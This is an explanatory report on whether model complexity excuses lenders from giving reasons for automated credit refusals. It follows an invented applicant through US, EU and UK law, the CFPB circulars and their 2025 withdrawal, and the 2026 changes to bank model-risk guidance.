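# Model complexity as no excuse for unexplained decisions: the positions of regulators and courts

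## What does it mean to say that complexity is no excuse?

Lenders, insurers and employers increasingly rely on statistical models to make decisions about people, and some of those models are so complex that nobody can say exactly how they produced a given result. In many places, the law requires a firm to give reasons when it refuses someone credit or makes a decision about them entirely by automated means. Authorities in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have said, in differing terms, that a firm still has this duty when its model is too complicated to explain. The Article 29 Working Party, which then advised on data protection in the EU, put it bluntly in a footnote to its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017): "Complexity is no excuse for failing to provide information to the data subject", meaning the person whom the data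 describe. Authorities agree much less about what counts as giving reasons, and about what a firm must do when it has none to give.

Ana Ruiz, an invented applicant, is a nurse who applies online for a car loan. The lender has bought a model from a software vendor. The model uses 600 facts about her, including her income and how long she has lived at her address, to estimate the chance that she will fail to repay. Its estimate is 9 per cent. The lender refuses everyone above 7 per cent, so it refuses Ruiz within seconds, without any employee looking at her application. The model gave most weight to her house move four months ago and to two missed payments on her credit file, which actually belong to another woman with the same name.

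| | Can know | Cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruiz** | Her own finances, and that she has never missed a payment | Which facts counted against her, unless someone tells her; how other applicants fared |
| **The lender** | The 600 values, the score, the cut-off, and which of its borrowers later repaid | How the model combines the values, if the vendor keeps that secret; whether the people it refused would have repaid |
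| **The vendor** | The model's design, its parameters and the data that trained it | That the missed payments belong to someone else; possibly, why these 600 values together gave 9 per cent |
| **The supervisor** | The lender's records and test results, and patterns across thousands of decisions | Ruiz's own case, unless she complains or an examiner happens to pick it; the inner workings of the model, if the lender never obtained them |

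The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned in 2022 that even the developers of some credit models may not know the reasoning behind them. Lenders can understand the models even less than the developers do. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, cites a UK survey in which half the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers.

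Ruiz knows that she paid on time, but the lender's file wrongly records missed payments. Until the lender tells her that missed payments counted against her, neither of them has reason to look for the error.

### Who the authorities are

Where Ruiz could complain depends on where she lives and who refused her. In the United States, the main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending. Under the Act and Regulation B, which fills in its details, a lender takes an "adverse action" when it refuses credit, closes an account or changes an account's terms unfavourably. It must then send an adverse action notice that either states the specific principal reasons, meaning the factors that contributed most to the decision, or tells the applicant how to obtain them.

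The CFPB writes Regulation B and enforces federal consumer finance law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices generally, and enforces the credit statute against many nonbank lenders. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises bank holding companies and many state-chartered banks. The OCC and the Federal Reserve also review model risk management, meaning the testing, documentation and oversight of a bank's models. Their latest joint guidance sets no enforceable standards (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

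If Ruiz lived in the EU, she would rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. Each member state has a data protection authority, which hears complaints and can order a firm to hand that information over. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law for national courts at their request. It does not decide the underlying dispute, as the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains, but its answer binds other national courts that face the same issue.

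In the United Kingdom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which is derived from the GDPR. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

Bank supervisors and consumer regulators tend to ask different questions about the same model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, and found that they addressed a firm's understanding of its models but did not explicitly cover its responsibility to the customers those models affect. A bank could therefore satisfy its supervisor that it manages the model well and still send Ruiz a letter that doesn't explain its decision.

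### What makes a model a black box

A black-box model is one whose users, and sometimes its builders, cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output. A model can have many inputs without being a black box. Suppose the lender used a scorecard with 600 lines, each adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for one fact, whatever else was true of the applicant. Each missed payment, for example, would take off 40 points. A patient reader could work out how each fact had changed Ruiz's score. Such a scorecard is an inherently interpretable model, which means that its structure shows how each input affects the output.

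In the vendor's model the inputs interact. A missed payment may count heavily against someone who has just moved and hardly at all against someone with ten years at one address, and the difference may shrink if the applicant's income has risen. With hundreds of inputs, there are too many combinations to list. There is then no single answer to how much the missed payments counted against her, because it depends on which other facts one holds fixed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make a stronger claim about deep neural networks, where many layers of calculation lie between input and output. They argue that nobody can conclusively attribute the result to particular combinations of the data. Some car lenders already use scoring models with more than a thousand input variables, according to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025).

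*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), a paper on how people contest automated decisions, distinguishes opacity that comes from complex techniques from opacity that companies create deliberately to protect trade secrets. The two look identical to Ruiz, but they call for different remedies. A court can order a vendor to produce a secret scorecard, but such an order would not make a neural network easier to understand. The Court of Justice has held that a firm claiming a trade secret must show the protected information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

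### Explanation, disclosure and audit

Demands for "transparency" cover at least four different things, and Ruiz's lender could supply any one of them without the others.

It could explain the one decision. A letter might name the two missed payments and the recent move, or tell her that she would have had the loan if her file had shown no missed payments (a counterfactual explanation). She would not learn how the model treats anybody else, or know whether the letter was right. With a black-box model, the reasons usually come from a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards and which only approximates the model.

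Or the lender could explain the whole system, for example by publishing that repayment history carries about a third of the weight across all applicants and income about a fifth. Ruiz would still not know why it rejected her application, since a factor that matters greatly on average may not have mattered in her case. Specialists call an explanation of one decision "local" and an explanation of the whole model "global". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that developers, validators and regulators mostly want the global explanation, while a customer who has just been refused a loan wants the local one.

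Disclosing the code would give her the program and the numbers it learned in training. She would have a complete description of the calculation and very probably understand none of it. The Court of Justice has ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation, because a layperson can follow neither. Under the Working Party's guidelines, a firm can meet its duty without revealing the full algorithm.

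An audit can test a model's results, or the controls around it, without explaining any single refusal. At several credit card lenders, CFPB examiners compared outcomes between groups and found that Black and Hispanic applicants did disproportionately badly. They then built alternative versions of the lenders' models, most of which appeared to narrow the gap substantially while predicting about as well. The examiners could compare outcomes across many applicants without knowing why any particular one was refused. Conversely, a lender could send accurate letters to everyone it refused while a pattern against one group went unnoticed, since no recipient sees the other letters. Auditors can also examine the explanations. When CFPB examiners did this at car lenders, they found that the firms had not checked whether their method of choosing reasons gave accurate ones.

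Official bodies do not clearly separate these things, and they have no agreed definition of explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect several. US agencies define it as how an AI system uses inputs to produce outputs. The PRA asks how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and the OECD asks whether the people affected can understand how the outcome arose. A vendor's detailed technical report might meet the US definition but neither of the others. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that explainability comes in degrees, so an examiner's honest finding will often be "yes, to a certain extent".

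### What reasons are for

Lawmakers, courts and researchers have claimed four main purposes for giving reasons, and a refusal letter serves some of them much better than others.

Detecting and deterring discrimination is the purpose closest to the origins of the US rule. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on black-box credit models, quotes an appeals court's view that creditors who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. This deterrence argument assumes a lender who might otherwise choose to discriminate, but a model can pick up a bias from its training data without anyone choosing to discriminate. Ruiz's letter might raise a suspicion if it cited something odd, such as her neighbourhood, but she would need figures for other applicants to confirm it, and getting them would require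 an audit.

The letter is most useful for correcting errors. According to a 1976 Senate report cited in the circular, applicants who learned the reasons for a decision should be able to correct the mistake if the lender had acted on misinformation. The words "missed payments" would be enough to prompt Ruiz to check her credit file.

Reasons can also help applicants do better next time. One interviewee in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of attitudes to automated decisions, found it frustrating that someone with a low credit score might have no way of learning how to improve it. US law only partly serves this aim, because the official interpretation of Regulation B requires the lender to name the factor but not to describe how or why it counted against the applicant. Ruiz could be told "length of residence" without learning whether she should wait six months or three years.

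A person may want to challenge the decision itself, and the Court of Justice treats this as the main purpose of the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions. As another interviewee put it, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses public submissions on the subject, the person has to know that a decision has been made and that there is a way to contest it, needs enough information to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, and then needs a route to a review. Reasons help only with judging whether a challenge is worthwhile. If the lender's complaints desk has no power to overrule the model, even a perfect explanation brings Ruiz no closer to a loan, which is why the Working Party insisted on a reviewer with the authority to change the outcome.

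*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an influential academic statement of these aims, lists understanding the decision, contesting it, and knowing what to change to get a better result. It does not list addressing discrimination as a separate aim. That is reasonable for a list of what one person can do with an explanation, and it suggests that the case against biased models should not rest entirely on letters to individuals.

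### The strict and the lenient reading

On the strict reading of "complexity is no excuse", a firm may not use a model whose decisions it cannot explain. If neither the lender nor the vendor can accurately say what counted against Ruiz, the lender should not have used the model to decide about her and must find one it can explain. On the lenient reading, the firm may keep the model but must still give her an explanation of the decision that she can understand.

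Authorities differ over which of these they hold. The CFPB's circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03*, took the strict view that US credit law does not permit complex algorithms when using them leaves a lender unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter still about models bought from vendors. It requires a bank to treat any such model that it does not fully understand as unfit for purpose. The Court of Justice is more lenient. It held that complexity cannot relieve a firm of the duty to explain, and said what the explanation must convey, but it did not rule on which models a firm may use.

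Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a more openly lenient policy, under which bank supervisors would let firms use a model that falls somewhat short of the normal standard of explainability if it performs unambiguously and significantly better than simpler ones. In exchange, the firm would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer human oversight and automatic halts in extreme conditions. Those safeguards protect the bank and its customers as a group, but Ruiz would not learn about the missed payments from them.

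How much the two readings differ depends largely on how accurate an explanation has to be. If it must be accurate, a lender that cannot honestly explain its model breaks the lenient rule with every refusal it sends, so the lenient rule has the same effect as the strict one. If a rough approximation is enough, almost any model passes. The CFPB's circular did not rule out post-hoc explanations, but lenders had to be able to validate them, and the agency warned that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) argued in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* that without technology that can explain black boxes, a legal right to an explanation will either remain without effect or outlaw many of the systems in use. In their judgment, no practical and widely applicable technology of that kind had yet appeared.

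## What did the CFPB tell lenders about black-box models, and does it still hold?

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB told US lenders, in two policy documents called circulars, that they must give accurate and specific reasons for refusing credit, however complex their models are. It withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. The duty is still in force because it comes from a statute and a regulation, which the withdrawal did not change. But lenders no longer have the CFPB's published view of how the duty applies to a model nobody can explain.

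### The duty to give reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, but the Act did not originally require them to explain a refusal. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2021), Congress added that requirement in March 1976, in the same amendments that extended the Act to race, colour, religion, national origin and age. Lenders had a year to prepare.

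The legislators were thinking of fairly ordinary facts that a loan officer of the 1970s could read off an application form. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes a passage from the legislative history about applicants who had been told only that they did not meet a lender's standards. The legislators hoped these applicants would benefit from knowing that the problem was a short residence in the area, a recent change of job or already overstretched finances.

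The statute requires a statement of reasons to contain the specific reasons for the adverse action. The lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It can either send the reasons at the same time or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender has another 30 days to reply. Ruiz might therefore wait two months for her reasons even if she asked on the day the refusal arrived. Lenders that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give their reasons orally.

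Regulation B requires the reasons to be the principal ones as well as specific. Under its text, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender may not simply refer to its internal standards or tell the applicant that she failed to achieve a qualifying score. Ruiz's lender could not satisfy the rule by writing that her estimated risk was 9 per cent and its limit was 7 per cent, even though that is why it refused her.

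The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official interpretation of the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one because it looks strange. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for turning her down, the lender must tell her so, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

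The commentary also covers lenders that combine a model with human judgement. If the lender refuses an application on the model's score alone, the reasons must come from the factors the model scored. If the applicant passes the model but an employee then rejects her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. If the application falls into a grey band where the score doesn't decide the outcome, and an employee refuses it after further review, the reasons must come from both stages. Where a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

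However, the lender need only name each factor, not say how or why it counted. This is a large concession, since it requires much less than most people mean by explaining a model. A lender could comply while understanding very little about how its model combines 600 inputs, as long as it could reliably identify the two or three that contributed most to each denial. That is easy for a scorecard, but when the inputs interact, identifying those factors may be the hardest part of explaining the decision.

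### Key factors in a credit score

Ruiz's letter would probably contain another list, which comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only creditors, whereas the FCRA governs credit bureaus and anyone who uses their reports, including employers, landlords and insurers. Anyone who takes adverse action based on a report must tell the person affected that she can get a free copy of it and dispute any errors in it.

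If the firm used a credit score, it must also disclose the score, the range of possible scores, the date, the source, and up to four key factors that hurt the score. It may list a fifth if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the person's credit. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) listed these items when it implemented a change in the statute.

The key factors explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision. Suppose the credit bureau lowered Ruiz's score for missed payments and high card balances, while the lender's own model gave most weight to the missed payments and her recent move. The card balances would be a key factor but not one of the lender's principal reasons. Her move would be a principal reason, even though it could not be a key factor if the bureau's score does not use addresses. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender therefore cannot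 substitute a list of key factors for the specific reasons it refused the loan. It also cannot just disclose that it consulted a credit report. If it refused the loan because of overdue debts on the report, it has to give those debts as a reason.

The two disclosures are most useful together. Ruiz would learn from the lender's reasons that missed payments counted against her, and from the FCRA notice where to find the record and how to dispute it.

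### The accommodating post of 2020

The Bureau first discussed machine learning and refusal letters at length in a July 2020 blog post, the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*. Mondaq's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons for Taking Adverse Action* attributes the post to Patrice Alexander Ficklin, the director of the Bureau's fair lending office. About 26 million American adults had no credit record at the national bureaus, and another 19 million had too little on file for a widely used scoring model to rate them. Ficklin was hopeful that AI might let lenders assess some of these people, but thought uncertainty about the rules, including the notice rules, might be holding lenders back.

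The post mainly reassured lenders that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility". A lender does not have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant or why it predicts repayment, or choose its reasons from a set list. But Ficklin limited this reassurance to models whose "variables and key reasons are known", even if the relationships between them are not intuitive, so it does not cover the hardest case, a model whose key reasons are unknown.

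Lenders could easily miss this limit. The American Financial Services Association, which represents consumer lenders, described the post in *CFPB Offers Assistance with Adverse Action Notices in Artificial Intelligence Underwriting* (2020) as allowing flexibility even where the AI process is inherently hard to explain. That summary overstated what Ficklin wrote. The post left open how a lender using AI should determine the principal reasons, how accurate the available explanation methods are for deep learning and similar models, and how to word the results so that they are both faithful to the model and understandable.

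Ficklin invited lenders to explore these questions through the Bureau's programmes for testing new products and disclosures, two of which could shield a participant from liability. The findings might eventually support an amendment to Regulation B or its commentary. Within weeks, the Bureau issued a request for information on the whole regulation. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) reported that one question was whether to modify the notice requirements for credit decisions that rely partly on AI.

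### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

No amendment followed. On 26 May 2022, under new leadership, the Bureau published Circular 2022-03, which addressed the case Ficklin had left open. It said that lenders must still give specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. It added that a lender's lack of understanding of its own methods is "not a cognizable defense against liability".

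Legally, this second statement means only that a lender that sends a vague or inaccurate letter cannot blame the model. It does not require lenders to understand their models in general, so a lender whose letters were accurate would not violate it, even if its staff could not say why the model worked.

But the lender has to know that the letters are accurate, so the CFPB required lenders, in an endnote, to validate any post-hoc explanation they used. If a tool identified the missed payments as the factor that counted most against Ruiz, the lender would need evidence that they had counted most in the model. The Bureau did not say what evidence would be enough, how large an error it would tolerate, or what a lender should do when two reputable tools disagree.

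After the circular appeared, the Bureau added a note at the top of the 2020 post describing it as an incomplete account of the law. That description is fair, because the two documents quoted much the same passages of the commentary, and nothing in the post allowed a lender to guess at its reasons. They differed mostly in emphasis and in how they treated a model without identifiable reasons, which the post presented as an open problem and the circular as unlawful.

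The second document, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), was about how lenders word their reasons. Regulation B includes sample forms, and the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* says that using them properly satisfies the duty to state reasons. The forms contain a checklist of common reasons, written long before lenders began buying data about people's shopping. A lender with an unusual model may be tempted to tick the closest item.

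The Bureau told lenders that if the true reason was not on the checklist, they could not tick the closest one. They had to change the form or tick "other" and write the reason in. They also had to avoid labels so broad that they hid the actual reason. If an algorithm refused a person because of her profession, the CFPB considered that "insufficient projected income" would probably be an inadequate reason, even though the lender might see the refusal as a judgement about her future earnings. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as well. The lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods.

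These examples go further than anything in the commentary, though they follow its logic. Since the lender need not explain how a factor affected the decision, the applicant learns only the factor's name. A nurse who reads "insufficient projected income" may send in her payslips and apply again, but this will not help if her profession was the real reason for the denial. The CFPB argued similarly in a footnote that precise naming matters more when a factor is less intuitive. The Bureau also cautioned that naming a factor honestly does not make it lawful to use, since it might still discriminate.

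### The withdrawal of May 2025

On 12 May 2025 the Bureau, now under Acting Director Russell Vought, withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, lists 8 policy statements, 7 interpretive rules, 13 advisory opinions and 39 other items. Some dated from 2011, and some from the first Trump administration.

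The notice, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gave three grounds for withdrawing all the documents. First, the Bureau now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the compliance burden, and it preferred to withdraw everything on the list while it reviewed each item. Second, it was cutting back enforcement, partly because other federal and state bodies enforce many of the same laws, so it saw no pressing need for guidance to steer that work. Third, it did not think reliance on the documents justified keeping them, since guidance is generally not binding.

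None of these grounds concerns black-box models. The Bureau complained that much of its past guidance contradicted the statutes, but its examples were about fees for account information and advances on wages. It did not argue that it had misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in either circular, and it did not offer a different reading. The notice does not give lenders permission to send inaccurate reasons.

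Vought described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", and the Bureau might reissue some of the documents, but its staff were not to enforce or rely on any of them in the meantime. The CFPB's running list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, includes both circulars. A table by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, still listed them as withdrawn when the firm updated it on 2 April 2026.

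The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, treated the withdrawal as a major rule, which is supposed to take effect no sooner than 60 days after Congress receives it. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025), the Bureau made the withdrawal effective on the day of publication, but the House and Senate did not receive it until October 2025. The Bureau also prepared no cost-benefit analysis and did not ask for public comment. GAO did not rule on whether the withdrawal was valid. The timing now makes little practical difference, because even a 60-day delay counted from the Senate's receipt on 27 October would have ended that December.

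### What the withdrawal left in place

The circulars never had the force of law. The CFPB described them as general statements of policy that advised the agencies enforcing consumer finance law and imposed no legal requirements on anyone outside the Bureau. A court deciding Ruiz's case would apply the statute and Regulation B, whether in 2024 or in December 2026.

Much of the circulars' guidance to lenders quoted or closely paraphrased those texts. The Bureau inferred the rest from them, and lenders can no longer cite a current Bureau statement for those inferences.

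| What the circulars told lenders | Basis that remains |
|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific | The statute and Regulation B |
| Reasons must be the principal ones, and a failing score is not a reason | Regulation B |
| Reasons must match the factors actually scored, however odd they look | Official commentary |
| Ticking the nearest item on a sample form is not enough | Appendix C to Regulation B |
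| A lender may not use a model if it then cannot give accurate reasons | Inference from the duties above |
| Not understanding one's own model is no defence | Inference: neither text has an exception for complex models |
| A lender must be able to validate post-hoc explanations | Inference from the requirement of accuracy |
| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague | Inference from the requirement of specificity |

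Some of these inferences are more secure than others. A lender could hardly defend an inaccurate letter by arguing that its model was too complicated, because the regulation requires accuracy from every creditor. Even the industry lawyers who criticised Circular 2022-03 accepted that. The ban on using certain models states the same point more loosely, since the legal duty applies to adverse actions rather than to models. A lender that used an inexplicable model only to approve people, and sent everyone else to a scorecard or a human underwriter, could take its reasons from that second stage. The examples about shopping and professions are the most open to dispute, because the Bureau wrote only that such labels would "likely" be insufficient, and another agency or a judge could decide differently.

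The duty has changed less than who might enforce it. The Bureau has announced that it will do less enforcement, but the statute also lets the FTC and the bank regulators act against creditors within their remits. In its withdrawal notice, the Bureau acknowledged that state attorneys general may sue under federal consumer finance law. Applicants can sue too. The leading appeals court decisions on the purpose of adverse action notices, *Fischl* in 1983 and *Treadway* in 2004, both came from suits by individuals. An applicant who sued today could still make every argument in Circular 2022-03, but could no longer cite it as the Bureau's current position.

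Some compliance material is out of date. PlainStamp's *CFPB Circular 2023-03*, for instance, offers lenders sample wording for a refusal letter that describes the law "as further interpreted by" the withdrawn circular. The Bureau's note on the archived 2020 post adds to the confusion by still sending readers to Circular 2022-03. The current sources to cite for the rule are § 1691(d) of the statute, § 1002.9 of Regulation B and the commentary on that section.

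### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

Parts of the regulation also changed in 2026. The Bureau proposed amendments in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, and adopted the amendments unchanged in a final rule published on 22 April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) made three main changes. It stated that the Act does not prohibit disparate impact, meaning a neutral practice that falls more heavily on one group without intent to discriminate. It narrowed the rule against discouraging people from applying. It also restricted the special credit programmes that for-profit lenders may run for disadvantaged groups.

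The rule did not amend § 1002.9, its commentary or the sample forms. On refusals, it only repeated that a lender that rejects an applicant for a special programme must still notify them as § 1002.9 requires. The Bureau traced the rulemaking back to its 2020 request for information, which had asked whether to modify the notice rules for AI, but it did not address that question. Another 2026 rule amended the part of Regulation B on small business lending and, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), narrowed an earlier requirement for lenders to collect data.

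The change on disparate impact indirectly affects the notice rules. Under the Bureau's new reading, a lender no longer breaches the Act merely because its model unintentionally disadvantages a group, though it would by deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or sex. A person turned down by a biased model therefore has fewer protections under the Act besides the refusal letter, which is poor evidence of bias.

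The change may not last. On 27 May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the Bureau in federal district court in Washington, arguing that it had exceeded its powers, Consumer Finance Monitor reported. They did not seek a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect on 21 July, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. A victory would undo amendments to other parts of Regulation B but would not change the duty to give reasons.

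### The complaint that the Bureau warned without guiding

Lenders' lawyers had a serious objection, that Circular 2022-03 gave lenders no method for identifying the reasons behind a machine-learning model's decisions. They did not dispute the Bureau's reading of the law. A post on the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law-firm blog, called the circular's statements "hardly novel", since Regulation B had never contained an exception for machine learning. The commentary to Regulation B describes ways to select reasons that suit traditional statistical scoring. In 2020 the Bureau admitted that it was unclear how these applied to newer models, and raised the possibility of amending the rules. Some months later it hosted an event where participants presented methods for extracting reasons from machine-learning models. The circular, issued a year and a half after that, warned lenders but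 did not endorse any of those methods.

One reply is that the regulation deliberately leaves the method to lenders. The commentary does not require any single method and accepts various ones. The lender chose the model, knows its data and can test an explanation tool before relying on it, so it is reasonable to expect the lender to find a method that works. An official list of approved tools might also have become outdated. Ficklin had expected more methods to emerge, and a lender using an approved but inferior tool would have had little reason to replace it.

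This answers only part of the complaint, because the freedom to choose a method is conditional. The commentary gives two example methods, both of which compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, and a lender may use any other method that produces "substantially similar" results. The examples date from 1982 and assume that each factor has its own score, as on a scorecard. In a model whose inputs interact, the missed payments have no such score, so a lender has nothing definite to compare its results with. It can be confident that it must give accurate reasons and still not know whether its method of finding them is acceptable.

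The CFPB was more helpful in Circular 2023-03, which showed lenders what inadequate wording looked like. But the agency assumed that the lender already knew the true reason and was choosing how to phrase it. The lawyers had asked for a test of whether an explanation tool had found the right factors, and neither circular gave one.

The withdrawal did not resolve the complaint either, because the Bureau took back the warning without offering a method in its place. In the same notice, it withdrew its January 2025 policies on no-action letters and sandbox approvals, through which a lender might have sought some assurance in advance. Kolodziej and Chastain argued in the legal news service Law360 that the withdrawal left the industry more uncertain (*CFPB's Guidance Withdrawal Deepens Industry Uncertainty*, 2025). A lender with a complex model must still satisfy the accuracy requirement in the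 commentary, and the only official examples of how to do so are more than forty years old.

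## What do the FTC, US bank supervisors and US states require?

The FTC and the bank supervisors can enforce the duty to give reasons against the lenders they oversee, but neither has a general rule that a firm must be able to explain its models. The FTC has to show that a firm broke a specific statute, deceived people or treated them unfairly. Bank supervisors told banks for fifteen years to understand their models, then in April 2026 replaced that guidance with a shorter version that banks can depart from without criticism. Some states have extended the duty to jobs, housing or insurance, though their rules exempt much ordinary lending.

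### What the FTC can and cannot demand

The FTC's broadest power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to her choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC cannot use this power against banks, so suppose Ruiz's lender is a finance company.

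If the lender told her that her income was too low when the model had penalised her missed payments, the FTC could call the letter deceptive. It could also call the lender's website deceptive if the site falsely promised that a person reviews every refusal. If the lender neither gave her reasons nor told her how to get them, it would breach the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the FTC also enforces.

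Outside credit, the FTC has much weaker legal grounds for requiring an explanation. Suppose an online marketplace uses a model to close Ruiz's account and won't tell her why. No federal statute entitles her to reasons, and a company that makes no claims about its model has not obviously deceived her. The FTC would have to argue that withholding the reasons was unfair and prove that it caused injury. It can demand documents from a company under investigation, but that does not give Ruiz an explanation.

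The FTC also enforces the FCRA, which might apply to the lender's vendor as well as the lender. A company that gathers facts about people and sells those facts to lenders to use in credit decisions is generally a consumer reporting agency, the Act's term for a credit bureau. It must take reasonable steps to keep its data accurate, show people their files and investigate disputes. These duties concern the data more than the model. The Act lets an agency leave risk scores and predictors out of the file it shows a consumer, subject to separate rules on credit scores. Ruiz could therefore have the other woman's missed payments removed without learning how the model had used them.

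### The FTC's advice of 2020 and 2021, and the joint statement

In an April 2020 blog post on AI and algorithms, Andrew Smith, then director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, advised companies to explain any algorithmic decision that denied a consumer something of value. He noted that credit law already required lenders to give the principal reasons for a denial, even if they might object that too many factors were involved. A lender therefore had to know what data its model used and how the model used them to reach a decision.

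That last step goes further than Regulation B, which only requires lenders to name the factors. For decisions outside credit, Smith only suggested that companies consider how they would explain a decision if a customer asked.

A second post, by the FTC attorney Elisa Jillson in April 2021, was mainly about bias and exaggerated marketing. Jillson encouraged companies to be open about their systems, for example by commissioning independent audits or letting outsiders inspect their data and code.

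In April 2023 the FTC, the CFPB, the Justice Department's civil rights division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, issued a joint statement on automated systems. They said many such systems were black boxes, sometimes even to their developers, which made it harder to know whether a system was fair. They promised to apply their existing powers to automated decisions but did not create a new duty to explain those decisions. The part about explaining credit refusals summarised the CFPB's Circular 2022-03, which the agency has since withdrawn.

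Section 5, the FCRA and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still bind companies, but the documents based on them never did. A finance company that ignored Smith's advice in 2026 would be liable only if it had also broken one of those statutes.

### What bank supervisors expected from 2011 to 2026

Bank supervisors worried instead that a bank might lose money by trusting a bad model. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk management, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

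Under SR 11-7, understanding a model was part of running it safely. Banks were supposed to document a model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, its limitations and its main assumptions. Validators were supposed to review whether its design and assumptions made sense, known as conceptual soundness, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", or critical review by people able to get a model changed. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), this depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

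If Ruiz's lender were a bank, its validators might have asked why a recent house move should predict missed repayments, and whether the pattern would hold in a recession. They would not necessarily have read her letter or checked whether the reasons in it were right.

Federal Reserve officials nonetheless turned to this guidance when they began to worry about black-box lending models. In a 2018 speech in Philadelphia, Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, named consumer credit as an area where understanding a machine-learning model was critical. She thought the existing model risk guidance was "a good place to start", according to the trade publication Risk.net's report *Fed's Brainard wary of black box AI models in consumer credit*.

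In July 2023, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that opaque models amplified the risks of using AI in lending, and described explainability as the degree to which the bank can understand how data and variables inform its credit decisions, ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported. He also promised that supervisors would check whether banks had proper risk management and controls for the new technologies, but neither the definition nor the promise mentioned the applicant.

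### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new joint guidance. The OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13 and the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2.

The agencies still say banks should check a model's conceptual soundness, compare its results with outcomes and monitor it in use. But they cut much of the detail about how to do so, including passages on reviewing the cases where staff override a model and on checking its computer code. They also put less weight on who does the checking. SR 11-7 had discussed reporting lines and pay as ways to keep validators independent of developers. Under the new guidance, as Orrick explains, the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation.

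The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from an earlier threshold of $1 billion. It may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. The OCC states that failing to comply with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". An examiner who found that nobody at a bank understood its lending model could therefore no longer object solely because the bank had departed from the guidance.

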